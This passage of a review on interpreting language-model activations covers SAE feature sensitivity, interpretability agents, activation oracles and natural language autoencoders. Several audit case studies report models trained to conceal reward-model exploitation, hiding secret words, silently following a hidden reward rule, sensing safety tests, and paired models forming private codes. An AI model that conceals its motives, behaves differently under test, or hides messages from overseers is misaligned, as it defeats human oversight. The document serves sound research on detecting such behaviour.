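Low clarity or responsiveness can still mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly names a concept the feature detects unreliably. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated unreliable detection by generating test texts from examples instead of from an explanation. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 texts that activate a feature and wrote ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

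This test was applied to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2 percent) on no more than a fifth. These shares are small, but a reader could not tell from the explanation that a feature was among them. If one of these features were explained as detecting harmful requests, it would miss at least half of them.

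The new texts resembled the old ones. In a blind comparison, human raters called 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from activating examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating texts. Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. The extent of the problem is uncertain because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which removed 79 percent of the sample in the largest SAEs.

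In early trials by Tian and colleagues, adding the automatic explanation to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions made the texts it wrote less likely to activate the feature. They think that some explanations were too general and led GPT-4.1-mini away from the pattern in the examples.

Prompts written for the purpose can also activate features that no text in a corpus activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as inactive on all its texts, and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. They activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream, mostly with just the start-of-text marker and a single token, but only 9 percent of those in another part of the layers. A feature that activates on such a prompt may still never activate in normal use.

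### Agents that run their own experiments

In the standard pipeline, the explainer reads a fixed set of examples and writes its answer once. An agent can instead use a failed test to improve the explanation. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes one for vision models, called MAIA. A model that handles both text and images proposes what a neuron responds to, then writes code to find, generate or edit pictures to test the idea. For example, it might replace a dog with a cat in an otherwise identical picture and check whether the activation drops. It then revises the explanation and tests again.

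*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to SAE features. GPT-5 reads ten activating texts, proposes four explanations, and writes a test text for each. It then accepts, rejects or refines each explanation depending on the activations. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

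Across 12 layers of three models, texts written from the agent's explanations activated the feature 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 30 percent for explanations made with Neuronpedia's method. On existing texts, average accuracy in predicting activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the explanations improved, because the first task favours narrow explanations and the agent had kept explanations whose test texts worked while revising. The study covered only ten features per layer.

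To guard against narrow explanations, Liu and colleagues also write near misses, which should not activate the feature. Their agent explains a feature's input, its output and the connection between them, and revises these explanations for up to ten rounds. On 100 features, the agent scored 91.4 percent on inputs, compared with 78.3 percent for the agent from *SAGE*. On outputs, it scored 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for token change.

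These comparisons give the new agent an advantage because, unlike the other methods, it revised its explanations using the same scores that the researchers then reported. It could also rewrite the test prompts when a score was low. A second model agreed with 87 percent of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs, which makes a biased judge less likely but does not remove the agent's advantage. A fairer test would score the final explanations on new prompts that the agent had no part in writing.

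Agents also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used about 758,000 tokens per feature, about 45 times as many as a scorer reads for detection. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE's thousands of features but feasible for a handful. Agents can also fail outright. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA with GPT-4o produced no description on the first run for about 30 neurons in two vision models.

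### How to tell whether an agent is right

One way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They used six published analyses that each assigned roles to the heads and other parts involved in a task. In the best-known task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

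Haklay and colleagues' agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran an average of 14 experiments or other tool calls per part. It matched the experts fairly well, but no better overall than the same model answering in one step from a fixed set of results. The extra experiments may have been useless, but Haklay and colleagues argue instead that agreement with experts is a poor measure.

Expert explanations may be wrong or incomplete. One published analysis describes an attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent graded against this analysis would lose marks for noticing the discrepancy.

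Claude may also have already known the answers. When asked about the "Mary and John" task without any experiments, it listed the heads and their published roles, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test how much this mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70 percent, then fell sharply. This suggests that Claude was using the evidence to some extent, but its stable accuracy up to that point could reflect either memory or an ability to disregard the shuffled results.

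Haklay and colleagues instead swapped the weights of two heads. If both heads do the same job, the model's output should barely change. They scored the agent's groupings on a scale from −1 to 1, by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Across five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The method needs no expert answers, but it tests only how the agent groups the heads, not whether it describes each group correctly.

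Researchers can avoid both faulty and memorised answers by testing explanation methods on functions they have built themselves. *FIND* (2023) is a collection of more than 2,000 generated functions with known rules. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". An agent that tests Japan and Mexico will miss the exception unless it also tests a South American country such as Peru. The study concluded that methods based on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretation reliably. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this conclusion may no longer hold. The design remains useful because researchers can generate new functions that no model has seen. Its weakness is that a unit in a real network may not follow a definite rule as these functions do.

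## Explanations written directly from a model's activations

Most of the explanations discussed so far are based on texts that activate a unit. Some newer methods don't need such texts. Researchers put an activation into a language model's prompt in place of a word and train the model to describe it. The description covers the whole activation instead of a single unit.

Training a model to describe activations is difficult because nobody knows the correct descriptions. Researchers can train it on questions they can answer from the input document, or judge its descriptions by whether another model can rebuild the activations from them.

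### Models that answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a reader model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from a target model's activations. A commercial language model wrote prompts that gave the target model a known property, along with questions and answers about that property, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Models without this training can sometimes read activations too, but less well, because they have never received such input.

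Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. Their readers, called activation oracles, also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after an activation. To test whether an oracle could find information absent from the text, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. They gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On open models, the oracle was right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 percent. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. However, the activations it received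 may not have contained all of that information.

An oracle can answer correctly by recovering the nearby words and guessing from them, so a correct answer does not prove that it has read the model's internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test with 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which a model wrote both when a maths problem was complete and when it lacked essential information. The model's internal state should have differed between the two situations, though the model may not always have registered that information was missing. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both. Oracles do pick up something beyond the text, because in another experiment one detected that researchers were steering a model towards pirate talk before the change was visible in the output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest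 improvements from training on questions that an oracle cannot answer by recovering nearby words.

The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering readers and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by 10 percent in either direction, though the narrow training data probably made the problem worse. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests a plausible answer, which a reader can agree with by guessing. They therefore regard unprompted descriptions as stronger evidence.

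### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the target model, the model whose activations they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, developed a closely related method at about the same time.

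In the earlier example of the token "40" in a medicine leaflet, the researchers run the leaflet through the target model and record the residual stream at that token in one chosen layer. They put this list of numbers, h, into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The rest of the prompt is a request for four or five short descriptions of h. The verbalizer might write that the text is a medicine leaflet, that it is stating a maximum dose, and that "40" needs a unit such as milligrams. The reconstructor reads only this explanation. It has the same layers as the target model up to the chosen one, and a final learned adjustment converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ.

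The verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, which has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarizes the features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The researchers train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

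After the warm start, the summaries play no further part. The two models now train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes explanations that led to smaller errors more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

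The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so their reconstructions still missed 20 to 40% of the variance. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

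An explanation can achieve a low loss without being true or even readable. If the explanation of "40" names the wrong medicine, the loss rises only if the mistake makes the activation harder to rebuild. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty keep the explanations in English but don't ensure that they are correct. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA whose warm start used deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, so showing that explanations are true requires evidence other than the FVE.

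### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks where they knew something the activations should contain. In one, the target model read about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked either the correct option every time or a wrong option every time, and the explanation had to reveal which. Scores on the five tasks rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification task rose from 83 to 86 percent.

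Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that read the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results show that explanations contain correct information and that training increases the amount, but not that an explanation reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that a model's activations contain but the model cannot or will not report. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text. It read at least 32 explanations per text, which may have helped, but the verbalizer's only input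 was the activations, so the information was evidently in them. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a test of this kind has to suit the model under study.

Models trained to keep a secret can also be used to test explanations against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the same model before fine-tuning. The NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models, which suggests that an NLA can remain useful after its target model has changed.

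Results on mathematical reasoning are weaker. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, had three open models answer about 900 competition problems without writing out any steps. They checked whether explanations of the activations at the last position before the answer mentioned reasonable methods and intermediate results. Their answer to the title's question was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

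More training can make explanations less informative in some respects. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score rose sharply during the first 100 iterations. After that, explanations became worse at revealing the period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction of the activation kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the activation may have displaced details that would help an auditor.

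### Hidden codes and copied text

Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would not notice. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered it only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests do not show that the explanations are true, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

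Copying the input would also allow good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the text, but an explanation of under 500 tokens cannot fit the longer texts used in training. Even a short quotation, however, can allow much of the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. They then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the variant reached about 0.8. The 0.64 is an explanation-free baseline, like the mark-counting rules for fuzzing, and most published FVE figures lack one.

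Comparing the explanations with SAE features is a way to check them without relying on the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the explanations and the features active on the same token, though they add that agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are often more specific than the features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving a verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature. For some features, the text passably matched the examples that activate the feature most. They call the trial "super unscientific" and do not know why it works, but the method would let researchers explain a feature such as 4,127 without collecting examples.

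### Case studies from model audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

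This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. This finding supports using the explanations to generate hypotheses. It is weaker evidence for the explanations' more specific claim that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, because such data could teach a model to switch languages without inferring who the user is.

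In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The explanations suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, showed the same thing. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed the one for the tool's answer. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

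Explanations in these audits also contain invented details. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and confirming them by other methods.

### Editing an explanation to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to intervene on a model by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

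Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked about half the time, and some outputs were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the reconstructor can translate a change of wording into a change of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because adding something about mice might produce "mouse" even if the verbalizer had invented the rabbit. Invention is unlikely here, since earlier research found the same rhyme plan in Claude Haiku 3.5 by a different method. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely in any context.

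The researchers avoided this last problem in a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, so the edit named no number. Adding the resulting vector at a single token made odd numbers much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every output was still a number.

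Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief about the reward that precedes the choice of number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that, because the vector carries the content of the edit, the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this weaker reading, the state would affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. A random vector is also a lenient comparison. An edit about a penalty for something unrelated would have shown whether any mention of penalties makes the model more obedient to the user. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

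### Checking for a belief that nobody can observe

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually detect it only when the model mentions it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

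There is no independent record of whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A grading model counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of these explanations referred to a test. The grading model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

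| What the researchers changed | Expected awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% of internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from the idea of a test | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| More realistic wording of the prompts | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

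Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the rate was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 percent on Claude.ai conversations. On seven of the ten tests with rates above 5 percent, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The 4 percent for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

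The three results fit the claim that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but they also fit other explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state registering only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. A model could register that a chemistry question looks like an exam question without concluding anything about its own situation. Steering seems to answer this objection because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The verbalizer may therefore have simply described that vector.

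The percentages are not estimates of how strongly or how often the model suspects a test. They depend on the number of explanations per transcript. If each explanation refers to a test with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

For p = 0.005, this is 22 percent. It would be 5 percent with 10 explanations and 63 percent with 200, although the model's state is the same in each case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

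The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its response. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The written suspicion was a small part of a long response, so the 50 randomly chosen tokens often did not include it. However, even the explanations of nearby tokens did not mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, because the model might answer dishonestly or infer from the whole transcript something it had not noticed earlier. The verbalizer receives only one activation, which limits what it can infer. It is still a complete language model, though, and they accept that it could add its own conclusions.

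### The choice of layer

An NLA normally reads a single layer. For the three Claude models in the main evaluations, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the network. Two public NLAs on Neuronpedia read layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, which are at about the same depth.

The choice of layer can determine what an auditor finds. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its responses, and to conceal this. Explanations from just before the midpoint of the network mentioned the scoring model's biases, while those from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the resulting odd habits but not the motive connecting them. The result of the rhyme experiment also depended on the layer. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" text had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently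 produced "mouse" when the NLA used activations from the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

Bazzani and Mossing took their standard NLA, which they had trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, and applied it to activations from other layers without retraining it. For six of the secret-word models, it revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. It also detected a concept they had injected at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

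They then trained an NLA that reads 28 layers at once but still rebuilds only layer 24. It was better than the standard version at finding both the early secret words and the injected concepts, and about as good or better on the other tasks. The information now reaches the verbalizer, but the loss still rewards reporting it only if that helps to rebuild layer 24.

The position in the text matters as well as the layer. In the secret-word models, explanations mention the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. An auditor who reads explanations for a few random tokens from a long response, as in the evaluation-awareness study, could miss the word.

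## False claims in explanations written from activations

NLA explanations often contain plainly false claims. An auditor has to decide which claims to believe, but can usually check only those about the input text. A confabulation is a fluent claim that the input text contradicts or does not support.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to find out which kinds of claims were reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims, checked them against the text and graded how specific they were. Broad claims were supported most often. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. One explanation of a passage about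 Korean historical records named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage never mentions.

Repetition was another sign of reliability. The researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, and claims in the final token's explanation were more often true if they also appeared in explanations for earlier tokens. However, repeated claims are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer explains similar activations at neighbouring tokens, and a bias from its training would recur too.

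The reconstructor provides only a weak check on any single claim. A claim that does not reflect the activation should not help to rebuild it, so the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, it grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. However, these differences were noisy in individual explanations.

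### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated three qualities that a single score would mix. They used the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges with different information:

- The utility judge reads only the explanation and answers questions about the text or about what the model does next.
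- The source-support judge reads the text and the explanation, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge reads only the explanation and counts unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

According to one text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked these names as contradicted by the text, and the writing judge marked them as inconsistent with one another.

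The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models all combined useful information with a great deal of confabulation:

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

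The questions were about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, which a judge can often infer from the gist of an explanation even when its details are wrong. Lek and colleagues therefore also built 658 pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without an explanation, the judge could only guess. Explanations from NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves raised the judge's typical probability for the right answer to 60–67 percent after the warm start and 68–82 percent late in training, so they conveyed some specific information.

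A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the model's internal state. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. A source-support judge would have marked the first mentions of Russian in the explanations of its activations as unsupported, yet they helped researchers find the faulty training data. Lek and colleagues therefore excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions of future text from their counts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses the word "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody has a record of the computation to check against. Still, hidden but accurate content is unlikely to account for most of the errors. A model might hold one wrong belief about Jonn Hart's name, but three incompatible versions of it seem to be made up.

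### What longer training does

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training for reconstruction should have gradually removed the false ones.

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B, and found that confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations slightly overstate the link, because the confabulation index averages unsupported claims with writing defects, and any two quantities that drift upwards during training will correlate. But the direct measurements also worsened after the warm start. The share of unsupported claims and the share of tokens they occupy rose by up to 11 percentage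 points, and each explanation gained between 0.7 and 1.0 writing defects. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent for an NLA on Qwen2.5 7B.

Longer training can make explanations more useful for some purposes and less useful for others. In Bazzani and Mossing's results, averaged over 12 training runs, explanations became worse at revealing a text's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. Scores for identifying a blogger's age group and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat after the first 100 of 500 iterations. Scores for revealing a secret word and an injected concept kept rising for most of the training, so no single stopping point would suit all these uses.

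Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may not contain the information when scores stay flat. If scores are still rising, the verbalizer may still be learning to report something that training rewards.

### Good reconstruction from false text

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments in which Claude's warm-start summaries were deliberately bad. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training for reconstruction removed the sentence from all explanations in fewer than 100 iterations. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, and the share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent after 100 iterations and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations have a length limit, so words that carry no information about the activation take space from words that help to reconstruct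 it.

False statements about the text were much harder to remove. When Claude wrote summaries that were meant to be entirely false, the NLA began with an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary version. By the end of training, it had learned to rebuild activations from false text almost as well as the ordinary version did, though only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible.

There are two likely reasons. First, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and the paragraph about the final token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA warm-started on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, false claims can vary predictably with the text. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A reconstructor could learn that such claims accompany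 texts about crafts. The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger NLAs.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5 7B by replacing each with a false alternative. If an explanation mentioned ibuprofen, for example, the altered version might mention paracetamol. The reconstruction score was

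r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original, and c₀ is the average similarity to activations from other texts. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The explanations averaged 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1 percent lowered the score by more than 0.05 when replaced. With a threshold of 0.02, the figure was 4.2 percent.

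These figures are lower bounds because the method is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Other results also indicate that the score depends mainly on the gist. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation, leaving the verbalizer to make them up.

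A false claim can also be essential to reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the real object was a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to read it as "lamp". When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, dependence on the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

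The paraphrasing and translation tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could miss a code of this kind, because a paraphrase of "mirror" still refers to a mirror. It is unknown whether large NLAs use such codes, and the small vocabulary of Dingeto's templates may have made the codes unusually easy to develop.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can be wrong about what an activation does, not just about details, and still let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify which activation it is.

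The paper's example is an explanation saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and the second claims a role for it, but the explanation's score doesn't depend on whether that role is real. If the claim about the role adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstructed activation.

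In deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims helped the score more than false ones. This is limited evidence that the score rewards truth, because every deleted claim was about the input text, and related falsehoods also helped more than unrelated ones. The second result makes sense if the score rewards closeness to the right activation. No experiment of this kind has tested claims about the model's own processing.

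The steering experiments are a better objection. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the rebuilt activation and the model's choice of numbers both changed, so the word clearly had an effect. The paper replies that the word selects a region of activation space, and that only the steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what this region does. That reply is right about the score, but it also concedes that an NLA provides a way to test its own explanations, which weakens the case against using them.

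The claim edited for the steering restated the rule about rewards in the system prompt. The result supports the view that this information influenced the model's choice. The edit did not test two other claims in the explanations: that the model suspected an alignment test, and that it was weighing odd against even numbers.

The paper proposes a routine check based on the same method. An auditor edits a claim about the state's role and rebuilds the activation. If the activation stays the same, the auditor marks the claim as unverified. If it changes, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether the model's behaviour fits the claim. The check should need few resources, but it works only for claims that predict some distinctive behaviour. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested may not predict any.

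### Could the text alone produce the explanation?

An explanation can also be true but reveal nothing about the model, if anyone could have written it from the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They studied two kinds of reader that predate NLAs, LatentQA and Patchscopes. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

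One study tested LatentQA and Patchscopes, which use a language model to answer questions from activations, on factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the same language model received the original text and the question, but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LatentQA both averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68 percent, LatentQA 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. The study also trained a model to recover the input text from activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This matched LatentQA on most tasks. A model reading activations could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

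To separate what the target model knew from what the LatentQA reader knew, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on facts about invented people. When the facts fitted a person's name, the reader named the correct country of origin 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, the reader's accuracy fell to 3 percent, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. When the countries and foods were made up, the reader gave no correct answers.

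They also tried the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the reader but not to the target. The reader answered between 12 and 45 percent of the questions correctly, although the target did not contain the answers. Guessing probably accounts for part of this, since there were few possible answers, but the test shows how a reader's explanations can reflect its own knowledge rather than the target's.

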